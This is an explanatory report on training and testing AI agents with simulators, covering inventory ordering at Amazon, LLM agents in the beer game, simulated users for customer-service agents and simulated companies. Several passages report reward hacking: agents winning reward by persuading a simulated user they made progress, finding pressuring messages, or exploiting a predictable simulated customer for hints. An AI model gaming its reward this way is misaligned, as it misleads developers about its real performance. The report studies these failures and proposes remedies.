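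For the first deployment, Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real values for each product and week by fitting a line through zero. A slope of 1 means that the two have the same scale. The slope was about 1.0 for sales and 0.9 for stock, but only 0.7 for orders and 0.67 for deliveries, so real orders were on average about 70% as large as simulated ones. They suggest that Amazon's systems may alter orders in ways the simulator leaves out, though they could not confirm this. Sales match well partly because the simulator replays demand, so a product's simulated sales are right whenever it is in stock, even if its orders are wrong.

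Wang and colleagues restarted the simulator from the real stock levels every week. When they let it run without restarts, errors built up, as the general bound for simulators would suggest. For deliveries, R², which measures agreement and equals 1 when all points lie on the line, fell from 0.47 to 0.12.

They then trained one forecasting network on simulated runs of the new policy and an identical one on real records from earlier policies. The table gives the average percentage error of each network's forecasts of total deliveries. "Corrected" forecasts use real data from the deployment. From the fifth week on, a linear formula, refitted weekly, adjusts each new forecast based on past errors.

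| Deployment | Training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 products | Real, earlier policies | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| 20,000 products | Simulated, new policy | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| 20,000 products | Simulated, corrected | 11.8 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 100,000 products | Real, earlier policies | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 products | Simulated, new policy | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
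| 100,000 products | Simulated, corrected | 12.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

In the larger deployment, imperfect simulated data about the right policy was far more useful than real data about the wrong policy. In the smaller deployment, the differences were within the margin of error. The correction helped mostly with short-range forecasts, but not for every model. In the larger deployment, a model that adds up separate predictions for each product became less accurate at one and two weeks.

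The year-long deployment also tested the no-reaction assumption, because Amazon had assigned products to the policy at random. If orders affect nothing outside the retailer, demand, prices, costs and delivery times should be the same for both groups of products. Prices and costs were the same, but demand was slightly higher under the new policy and deliveries took slightly longer. Both differences were statistically significant, though the policy accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in either. The assumption is therefore a good approximation but not strictly true.

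### Products that share a warehouse

So far, each product's orders have been a separate problem. In a full warehouse, an order for one product limits the orders for others, because kettles take up space that could hold toasters. The products then become agents in a multi-agent environment, even though one company owns them all.

*Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) uses an internal price to ration warehouse space. A coordinator charges every product λₜ for each unit it stores in week t, so the reward for a product with Iₜ units in storage falls from Rₜ to Rₜ − λₜIₜ. Suppose there is room for two more units, and one more kettle, toaster or lamp would be worth 5, 3 or 1. At a price of 2, the kettle and the toaster are worth storing but the lamp is not. Each ordering policy needs the price but no information about what the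 other policies are doing.

Goods ordered today take up space weeks later, so the right prices have to be found in advance, which is difficult. The coordinator is a neural network that forecasts the prices needed to stay within a given limit. Amazon's records contain only one history of warehouse capacity, and a coordinator trained on it alone could fail when capacity changes in some other way. Eisenach and colleagues instead generated many artificial histories with sudden rises and falls, applying domain randomization to warehouse space.

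Eisenach and colleagues tested the system on a year of replayed data for 250,000 products, with 100 artificial capacity histories, but did not run a live trial. Adding a coordinator reduced the average amount by which the learned ordering agent exceeded the storage limit from 31.4% to 2.4%. Its reward fell only from 102.1 to 100.7, where 100 is the reward of a conventional policy with no limit. The conventional policy with a standard planning method exceeded the limit by 5.3% and had a reward of 99.1. Many of the artificial limits were much tighter than real ones. The validity of replay now also depends on the products affecting each other only weakly, and the guaranteed margin of error grows with the square of the number of weeks instead of in proportion to it.

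Before setting a limit, planners want to know how all the products together would respond to a price. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues' *Ready from Day 1* (2026), which appeared five months before the October evaluation, adds a network that forecasts this response from a summary of the product range. The summary matters because two ranges with the same total demand can respond quite differently, for example if one contains more slow sellers that are no longer ordered once there is a small charge. The researchers varied the mix of fast and slow sellers during training. In simulation, prices based on a sample of about 20,000 products also worked for 500,000. On real data, the forecast of total deliveries was off by 15.2% in normal operation and by 11.1% when Amazon had cut its target for deliveries by a fifth. Only the forecasts have been tested on real data, so it is not yet known whether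 the prices would keep a real warehouse within its limit.

### Customers and suppliers who react

Customers can't see Amazon's inventory orders, but the orders affect the delivery dates they see, and people are more likely to buy when a page promises faster delivery. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten units of a product, all in New York. When four customers in Los Angeles each buy one, Amazon ships all four across the country at high cost. A better policy might keep five units in each city and serve the four customers locally. But the records contain only the first arrangement, so they don't show what the second would cost to run or how much customers would buy under it.

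Savorgnan and colleagues propose replaying page views instead of purchases. For each view, Amazon's software calculates the delivery date the customer would have seen under the new policy, and a model estimates whether the customer would have bought, given what they actually did. Suppose 5% of viewers buy when delivery is slow and 8% when it is fast, and 80 people in Los Angeles viewed the product with slow delivery. If the new policy offers them fast delivery, the four who bought it would still buy it, and each of the other 76 has a chance of 0.03/0.95, or about 3.2%, of buying it too. Expected demand rises from 4 to 6.4, so the five units in Los Angeles may no longer be enough, which replaying only the purchases would have missed.

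The method works because it only has to model how customers react to delivery dates (a faster date makes a purchase more likely) and because Amazon has records of customers who saw different dates. By contrast, simulated users used to train assistants have to react to whole conversations. Even for delivery dates, Savorgnan and colleagues had only preliminary results, from situations similar to those in the records.

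Gen-QOT captures some supplier reactions in the same way. For some products, it learned that suppliers deliver a smaller share of larger orders. But Amazon collected the data before the new policy existed, so Gen-QOT cannot have learned how suppliers would respond to months of that policy's orders. A trial on a few thousand products may not reveal this either, because those orders are a small part of most suppliers' business. If a retailer raised its orders by 31% across all its products, its suppliers might well conclude that demand was growing and order more materials.

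### The beer game

Business schools have used an exercise called the *beer game* since the 1960s to teach how such misunderstandings spread. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and try to keep the whole chain's costs low. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain, and pays for leftover stock and late deliveries. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

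Suppose customers have been buying 4 cases a week, and every firm keeps two weeks' worth of orders in stock, or 8 cases. One week, customers buy 5. The retailer now wants 10 cases in stock, so it orders 5 to replace what it sold and 2 more to reach the new target. The wholesaler receives an order for 7 cases and wants 14 in stock, so it orders 7 plus 6, or 13. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 31. The next week, customers buy 5 again and the retailer orders 5. The wholesaler's target drops back to 10, so it orders only 1. This growth of small changes in demand into large swings in orders is called the *bullwhip effect*.

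Replay would not work for the wholesaler here. For example, the retailer may have ordered 40 cases in week six because the old wholesaler had run out in week four. A wholesaler that had not run out would not have received that order, but a replay would still include it.

People cause part of the bullwhip effect by overlooking beer that they have ordered but not yet received, and then ordering it again. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which the effect persisted even though players knew how demand varied, prices were constant, and nobody had to order in batches or ration stock. The paper also cites other research in which language models made the same mistake of reordering beer that was already on its way.

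In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Many older models had costs about ten times as high as the students'. The best arrangement used Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, with improved prompts, shared data and spending limits. Over 30 games, its average costs were up to 80% lower than the student teams'.

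When Long and colleagues repeated a game with identical customer demand, the agents' orders differed from run to run, a problem that average costs don't show but a company would notice quickly. The differences were small for the retailer, larger for each firm further up the chain, and tended to grow during the game. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. Sampling several answers from the model and combining them did not fix it, which suggests that the cause is the model's ordering strategy and not just random variation in its wording.

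Further reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the results of the whole chain, improved cost and reliability the most. A fixed budget for each agent also helped, by preventing it from placing a huge order after running out of stock. A company can impose a budget without any training, whereas reinforcement learning requires access to the model and to cost data from every firm in the chain, which independent firms may be unwilling to share. Agents that have learned to order smoothly together might also do less well with a human wholesaler who over-orders, just as self-play agents in Hanabi did badly with unfamiliar partners.

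Joo and colleagues tested agents in a version of the game where a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port that supplies an importer for three days. All four firms receive a warning six days before the possible closure and an update four days later. Customers buy 4 units a day on average, so a closure would keep about 12 units from reaching the importer, and a simple rule is for the importer to add half of that, 6 units, to its stock. With conventional ordering policies, a small reserve of this kind at the importer slightly lowered the supply chain's average cost.

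Chains of language-model agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that followed the simple rule. Most of them also built up stock at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port does not supply directly. The warning raised the average cost for all four models tested, and the increase was statistically significant for two of them. Each model played only ten sequences of customer demand, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain. Even in runs where the port did close, the warning did not measurably lower any model's costs.

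## Assistants and customer-service agents trained with simulated users

Developers often have a language model play the user because they cannot replay recorded conversations. What a customer says depends on what the assistant has just said. Amazon could replay past demand because its customers never see the orders it places.

### The training loop

*τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024, is a common test of customer-service agents that works this way. It covers an airline and an online shop, each with a database and a set of rules that the agent must follow. In one retail task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When developers train an agent on tasks like this, each attempt has four steps:

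1. The simulated customer reads a private description of its goal and writes an opening message.
2. The agent sees the shop's rules but not the customer's description. It asks questions and uses software tools to look up or change the order.
3. The customer answers, and the conversation continues until the customer ends it or it reaches a length limit.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that a correct solution would produce. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ.

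In *GRPO*, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent makes a group of attempts at each task. An attempt's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed, none is better than average, so the agent learns nothing from the task. A simulated customer who is too helpful therefore wastes training and also makes the agent look more capable than it is.

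Training takes far more conversations than developers could hold with people. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained agents for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds a telecoms company and lets the customer act on the same system as the agent. Their 1,000 training steps, each with 64 tasks attempted eight times, come to about half a million conversations.

They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gives partial credit for reducing the number of database rows that differ from the target. Suppose a task requires changes to two records. Each outdated record counts twice, once for the old row that should be gone and once for the new row that is missing, so the count starts at 4. One correct change lowers the count to 2, halfway to the target, and earns the agent 0.5. If the agent then alters an unrelated record, the count returns to 4 and the agent loses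 0.5. The database blocks any action that breaks the company's rules, and the agent receives a fixed penalty for trying.

Many requests, such as help with a blog post, have no database to check, so another language model usually acts as judge. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* generates several possible continuations of a conversation with a simulated user, and a reward model scores them. Some developers let the simulated user set the reward. The prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) asks one model to write the user's next message and to rate the agent's last one as −1, 0 or 1. An agent trained this way can earn reward just by convincing the simulated user that it has made progress, and rewarding this kind of approval can also teach a model to deceive.

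### Replacing the simulated customer with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. They had 451 people living in the United States play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The participants read the same instructions as the simulator and talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much groups of people differ from one another. The researchers then ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

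Their *User-Sim Index* (USI) averages six scores, each from 0 to 100:

- Communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- Information, meaning how much detail the customer gives and how early.
- Clarification, such as how often the customer expresses doubt or asks what the agent means.
- Reactions, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcomes, meaning whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people.
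- Ratings, meaning whether the simulated customer answers a survey about the agent as people do.

The first four compare the rate of some behaviour in the simulator, M, with the rate in people, H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H).

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 47.6. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which gives a score of 6.7. To score outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and subtract the weighted average of these differences from 100. To score ratings, they subtract from 100 the average difference between the survey answers, as a percentage of the scale.

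| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

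DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but its style score was less than half that of a perfect match with people. Models with a higher general ranking did not reliably have a higher index, except among OpenAI's models. UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, did worse than most general models. Because the index mostly compares averages, a simulator could score well by being moderately polite in every conversation, even if real customers are either very polite or very curt.

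### How simulated customers make the job easier

In the air purifier task, the conversation took eight turns when a person played the customer, Daiki Johnson, and three when GPT-4o took the same role. The person gave a bare name and postcode, ran into an error, supplied a customer ID, and was not sure which order contained the purifier. GPT-4o gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, added unprompted that it had forgotten the order number, and then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message.

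Simulated customers were also gentler when something went wrong. When the agent pulled up the wrong trip in an airline task, the human customer repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right one, asked for help finding it, and told the agent to add bags to the reservation it had found. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to another request or approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

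The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It completed more when most general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the agent rarely has to deal with missing information or an impatient customer. The agent completed less than 63.6% of tasks with each of the four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour, but the researchers attribute this to those models' failure to follow the task instructions. A customer who forgets their request also makes the agent's job harder, so a low success rate does not show that a simulator is realistic.

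Customers played by newer models may be even easier to serve. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when leading models played the customer. They compare this with 63.6% when people played the customer, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If they reused that figure, part of the difference comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

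Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks, using a prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test shows that correcting one habit can make others worse, though it was small and covered only one prompt, and a better prompt might do better.

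The human results are also an approximation. The participants were paid to play a role, and someone who really owns a faulty air purifier may be more persistent or angrier. Only three people did each task, all participants used the same agent, and most were native English speakers.

### What the database check misses

After each conversation, the participants also said whether the agent had completed their task and rated eight aspects of the experience, including efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use the agent again. Their judgments of task completion were only weakly associated with the database reward (0.168 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement). They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. The quality ratings were almost the same whether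 the reward was 0 or 1.

The database check may be wrong in fewer than 70.6% of the failures it reports, because a customer cannot see whether the agent also changed a record it should have left alone. In other cases, the agent may have solved the problem in a valid way that the expected database doesn't allow for, and some τ-bench tasks have known errors. Correct refusals cause the opposite disagreement, where the check records a success but the customer doesn't get what they asked for. When people reported that company policy had ruled out their request and that the agent had explained this clearly, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases.

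The database reward therefore measures only whether the agent leaves the records in the right state, which is one part of good service. Training on it rewards an agent for being quick, clear or pleasant only where that helps complete the task. A language-model judge could rate those qualities, but probably too generously. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the length of the scale, but rated task completion slightly lower.

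### One assistant, several simulated users

Differences between simulated and real customers matter for training only if they change what the assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether they do by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and varying only the simulated user. Two judge models, which were given the user's goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10. The assistant was not given the goal, so its score depended partly on how well it worked out what the user wanted.

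All the simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest version followed a prompt to play a human with a given goal. A second version opened with a real person's first message and then continued on its own. A third was given a randomly chosen personality, such as that of an impatient user. For the last version, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models, to predict the next message the person had written.

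The table gives each assistant's average judge score, out of 100, with two simulated users. One is the simplest role-playing user, and the other is a new simulator, fitted to later WildChat conversations, that was not used to train any of the assistants. The last column gives results from WildBench, where other language models compared the assistants' answers to difficult requests from real users.

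| Simulated user in training | Score with the simplest role-player | Score with the new fitted simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Simplest role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personality | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% |
| Fitted to human messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% |

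As with the Hanabi agents, the scores with a familiar kind of partner hardly differ.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. In each of at least five turns, participants chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. They preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. Both differences are statistically significant.

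Participants often described its writing as more personal and better organised, though some found it too long when they wanted something short. On WildBench, its advantage over the assistant trained with the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where a right answer matters more than how the conversation goes.

The human study compared the fitted simulator only with the simplest role-player. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 63.9% of comparisons against the assistant trained with that role-player, but 58.5% against the one trained on varied personalities, so people might also see a smaller difference in the second comparison. The study also covered only writing and used an assistant that is tiny by current standards. But only the simulated user changed, so the result is good evidence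 that the choice of simulator affects how well an assistant works with people.

In the simulated tests, the gap also grew as conversations went on. Both assistants that Suh and colleagues compared did worse in later turns with the fitted simulator, but the one trained with a role-player declined more. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this by deriving a version of the simulation lemma for conversations, in which an early error affects every later turn. For example, if the assistant proposes a bad edit to a document, a person would reject it and ask for another, while a simulated user may praise it and move on. The assistant then never practises repairing such edits. Wang and colleagues also found that simulated users who know the correct answer may give it away too early.

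### Why larger role-playing models did not help

Suh and colleagues tested whether simulated users are unrealistic because the model playing them is too weak. They replaced the model behind the personality role-player with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, compared with 61.3% before, and neither change was statistically significant. Larger models did help when the simulators were fitted to human messages. The win rate was 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion.

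The likely reason is that the two kinds of simulator improve at different things. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) points out that developers train assistants to give complete, well-structured and unambiguous answers, whereas people phrase requests in their own ways, make only a partial effort and refine them as they go. A larger role-playing model writes more fluently and follows its prompt more closely, but its training does not reward it for writing the half-finished requests that real people send. Fine-tuning on human messages does, and a larger model can fit those messages more closely. In Suh and colleagues' tests, larger fine-tuned simulators were better at predicting real messages they had not seen before. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how realistically it plays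 a customer.

The two studies seem to disagree about fine-tuned simulators. UserLM-8B, trained in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, performed poorly in τ-bench. The tasks probably explain the difference. A τ-bench customer has to keep to a long list of facts and preferences, such as an order number and a refund method, while a WildChat user needs only a general aim. Fine-tuning on casual conversations can make a model sound more human but worse at keeping to such details. Zhou and colleagues did not train any agents, so it is also unclear whether training with a simulator that has a high User-Sim Index produces a better agent.

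### Simulator collapse

A simulated user can write natural-looking messages and still be a bad training partner if it always behaves the same way. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, call the resulting failure *simulator collapse*. They attribute it to *mode collapse*, the tendency of language models to give their most typical answer almost every time, even where people's answers would vary. An assistant trained with such a model learns a narrow strategy that suits the typical answer and fails with other simulators and with real users.

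Yu and colleagues formalize this argument mathematically. A simple model with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose an assistant is asking people to donate to a charity, and there are several types of listener. If pₖ is the share of type k among real people and sₖ(π) is the success rate of strategy π with that type, the strategy's real success rate is

J(π) = p₁s₁(π) + p₂s₂(π) + p₃s₃(π).

Half of real listeners respond to facts about the charity, 30% to a personal story and 20% to practical details about how to give. Always reciting facts persuades everyone in the first group and nobody else, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Asking listeners what matters to them and then adapting persuades 80% of each group, while the other 20% lose patience with the question.

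Now suppose the simulated listener responds to facts in 95% of conversations. Reciting facts then succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator, while asking first still succeeds 80% of the time. Training therefore favours reciting facts, as it would whenever the simulated listener responded to facts in more than 80% of conversations. The developer expects a 95% success rate but gets 50% with real people.

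Longer training makes recovery less likely. In about two thirds of groups of eight conversations, all eight simulated listeners would be fact-lovers, so comparing conversations within the group would provide no evidence in favour of asking first. As the assistant recites facts more often, it also stops trying alternatives. Yu and colleagues found that training with a single simulator also reduced the variety of the assistant's own behaviour.

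The agent may learn a narrow strategy that would not work on any real person. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, an essay by researchers who build such simulators, gives the example of a message that pressures the simulated user into cooperating. If such a message exists, an agent will find it with enough reinforcement learning, even though real people would not give in.

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the simulator model describes a range of possible replies with their probabilities, and the program draws one at random. In the charity example, the model might list facts at 50%, a story at 30% and practical details at 20%, even though it would nearly always choose facts if asked for a single reply. Asking first would then score higher in training, as it should. The method needs no human data, but it relies on the model estimating fairly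 accurately how people vary.

*Co-Training* uses a form of population training in which the simulated users also learn. That may be a weakness, because partners who learn alongside an agent can adapt to its habits. In Overcooked, people did better with an agent that had trained with a varied set of fixed partners than with one from a jointly trained population.

Yu and colleagues tested both methods on τ²-bench, CooperBench (a test of cooperation), and a task of persuading someone to donate to charity. Verbalized Sampling raised success in held-out tests by up to 9% compared with training against one simulator, and Co-Training raised it by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar improvement.

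### When the training reward keeps rising

Zeng and colleagues found a direct example of an assistant that fits its simulator too closely. They trained agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer each time, but changed its *temperature*, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. A temperature of T raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that chooses among three words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1 would choose the first 99.4% of the time at 0.1.

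The agent's training reward rose faster and reached a higher level when the simulated customer's temperature was 0.1 than when it was 1. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in τ²-bench, the success rate of the agent trained at 0.1 rose and then fell, while its training reward was still rising. The agent trained at 1 kept its success rate. Both runs used the same customer model and tasks, so the fall probably came from the customer's predictability. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that got extra hints or more favourable answers from that particular customer.

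The developer could not have detected this problem from the training reward, even though the reward came from an exact database check. The agent did reach the correct final state with its training customer, but it had learned to rely on help that other customers did not give.

In Zeng and colleagues' main result, training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%, close to GPT-5's 80.0%. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the training and the test of their agent, while GPT-4.1 played the customer in GPT-5's test. Their agent may have overfit to its customer, although training with the more random customer makes this less likely. A fair comparison would test both agents with the same unfamiliar customer.

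Raising the temperature takes almost no effort, so developers have little reason not to do it. However, it mainly varies the simulated customer's wording. It doesn't make a cooperative customer withhold an order number or lose patience. The polite, uniform customers in Zhou and colleagues' study ran at their default settings.

### Training the simulator to be difficult

Phan and colleagues at Meta designed their simulator, MIMESIS, to add such behaviour. They first fine-tuned small models on the human side of real conversations, then added examples from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which people also explain why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. These examples taught the simulator to write a private thought before it answers. The researchers also used ThoughtTrace to compile a list of 13 awkward behaviours, including judging the assistant by criteria the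 user has not mentioned, gradually changing the requirements, and not answering clarifying questions.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator when to show these behaviours. A simulated customer earned reward for showing the chosen behaviour at a suitable moment, sounding natural and sticking to the facts of the case. It lost reward for describing the behaviour instead of acting it out, for example by announcing that it was about to be uncooperative.

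On RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones, MIMESIS scored 94.0 and the best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. MIMESIS also led on another benchmark, SOUL, but that result is less informative because Phan and colleagues had trained MIMESIS on SOUL's tasks.

They then trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, and tested both in a thorough form of cross-play, using eight environments and nine simulators that neither agent had encountered in training. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 and did better with all nine simulators.

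Another method raised the average to 31.09 by using the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads what the simulated user thought of a reply and writes a short note on how to improve it. A copy of the agent then rereads the reply with the note. At one setting of the method's sensitivity, a word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 2/3 in further training, and a word it makes a third as likely gets a weight of 1/4. The agent thus learns which parts of a reply helped the user, which it could not learn from a single score for the whole conversation. But the thoughts come from the simulator, so if the simulator misjudges what people want, the coaching teaches the agent that mistake in more detail than a single score would.

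### Tests with people and tests with other simulators

The remedies differ in where they get more realistic or varied behaviour, and in how their developers tested the result.

| Remedy | Source of realism or variety | Who the trained assistant was tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human messages | Real conversations | People and other simulators |
| Verbalized Sampling and Co-Training | The model's own range of replies, or several simulators that keep learning | People and held-out tests |
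| Personality prompts | Written descriptions | Other simulators |
| Higher temperature | Random choice of words | One other simulator |
| MIMESIS | Real conversations, reported thoughts and 13 awkward behaviours | Nine other simulators |

Testing with unfamiliar simulators is much better than testing with the training partner, but it can still be very misleading, as Suh and colleagues' results show. People had no preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the simplest role-player, even though the trained assistant scored 73.0 with a simulator it had never met and the untrained one scored 61.1. That simulator was fitted to human messages, so it was a more demanding test than most. The judge models that scored these conversations had also supplied the training reward, which may explain part of the apparent gain.

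Phan and colleagues' agents may well work better with people too, since they learned from a simulator built on much more human data than a role-playing GPT-5.5. But a gain of three to five points with other simulators does not establish this. Those simulators are also language models, and some of their shared tendencies, such as answering a long list of questions without complaint, could favour the same agents.

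Fine-tuning on human messages currently has the clearest support, because Suh and colleagues isolated its effect and tested it with people. It requires conversations from the setting where the agent will be used, since an airline's customers may behave quite differently from people asking a chatbot for a story. A company could also combine the methods by fitting several simulators to its own customers' messages and drawing varied replies from each, though none of these studies tested that combination.

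Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people that covers every area and includes easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, developers know that the simulator's ranking was misleading. Developers should recruit new people each time they improve the simulator, because a simulator fitted to one group's conversations will look realistic when compared with that group.

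## Office agents trained and tested in simulated companies

Office work requires an agent to notice what needs doing, find out who has the missing details, and keep several jobs moving at once, whereas customers bring their problems to a customer-service agent one at a time. To train or test agents for office work, developers build simulated companies with their own software, records, rules and staff. In *TheAgentCompany*, an early simulation of a small software firm, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help. Newer simulated companies have more colleagues and longer tasks, and some developers now use them for training as well as testing.

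### How developers build a company

Most simulated companies have five parts:

- Software, such as working copies of email, calendar, chat and ticketing systems, which the agent reads and changes through tools.
- Records, such as invented customers, orders, invoices and company policies.
- Colleagues, played by language models or scripts, who usually know only what their own job requires.
- Tasks, such as answering a complaint or preparing a report.
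- A checker, usually a program that inspects the records after the agent has finished.

A developer can write all of this by hand or generate much of it. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a language model expands a short description of the business into a detailed profile. The generator then adds staff positions with access rights, and then events. Ordinary code works out the correct outcome of each event from the rule that governs it. In one example, three training runs finish at a lab that allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The agent sees the records and a colleague's request but not the correct outcome, so it has to find out which runs it may compare.

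The checker should accept any valid way of doing the job. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes this approach in ThinkingBox, a set of simulated business tasks from Microsoft. Its checks ignore the order of the agent's steps but reject wrong, missing or extra changes to the records. In the version that Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes, the agent cannot see the grading details, and a software breakdown does not count as a failed task.

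Breakdowns in the training software can teach an agent something false. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives an example from a project that trained a model to paint watercolours. When the program that displayed or scored a painting failed, the model received a reward of zero, as if it had painted badly. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of training.

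Simulated companies are still much tidier than real ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that many contain only the systems and data their tasks need, with no history of past operations. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) lists other things its own simulated company leaves out, including people's preferences, informal communication habits and incomplete records.

### A workday in ORGWorld

*ORGWorld* (Wong, December 2026) presents 56 simulated companies, each with one nine-hour workday. The agent has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a company handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine requests and runs a project across departments, while new tasks and events arrive during the day. Only its colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so it has to ask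 them and follow up.

An invented workday at a furniture maker shows how these demands interact. At nine, the agent learns that it must get a new timber supplier ready for orders by five. Legal has to review the contract before finance can open an account, so the agent writes to the lawyer and starts on the day's invoices, which need a manager's approval above a certain amount. At eleven, a shop reports a damaged delivery, and the handbook requires an answer within an hour. At noon, the lawyer asks for a missing tax form. If the agent is busy with the delivery and forgets the lawyer's message until four, finance won't have time to open the account by five.

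Programs check the results, the deadlines and a list of prohibited actions. The agent passes the day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. In the invented example, an agent that paid one large invoice without approval would fail the whole day, even if the supplier was ready by five.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models tested, 13 solved fewer than 20%. The eight-day difference between the top two could partly be luck, but the gap between them and the 13 weakest models is too large to be luck.

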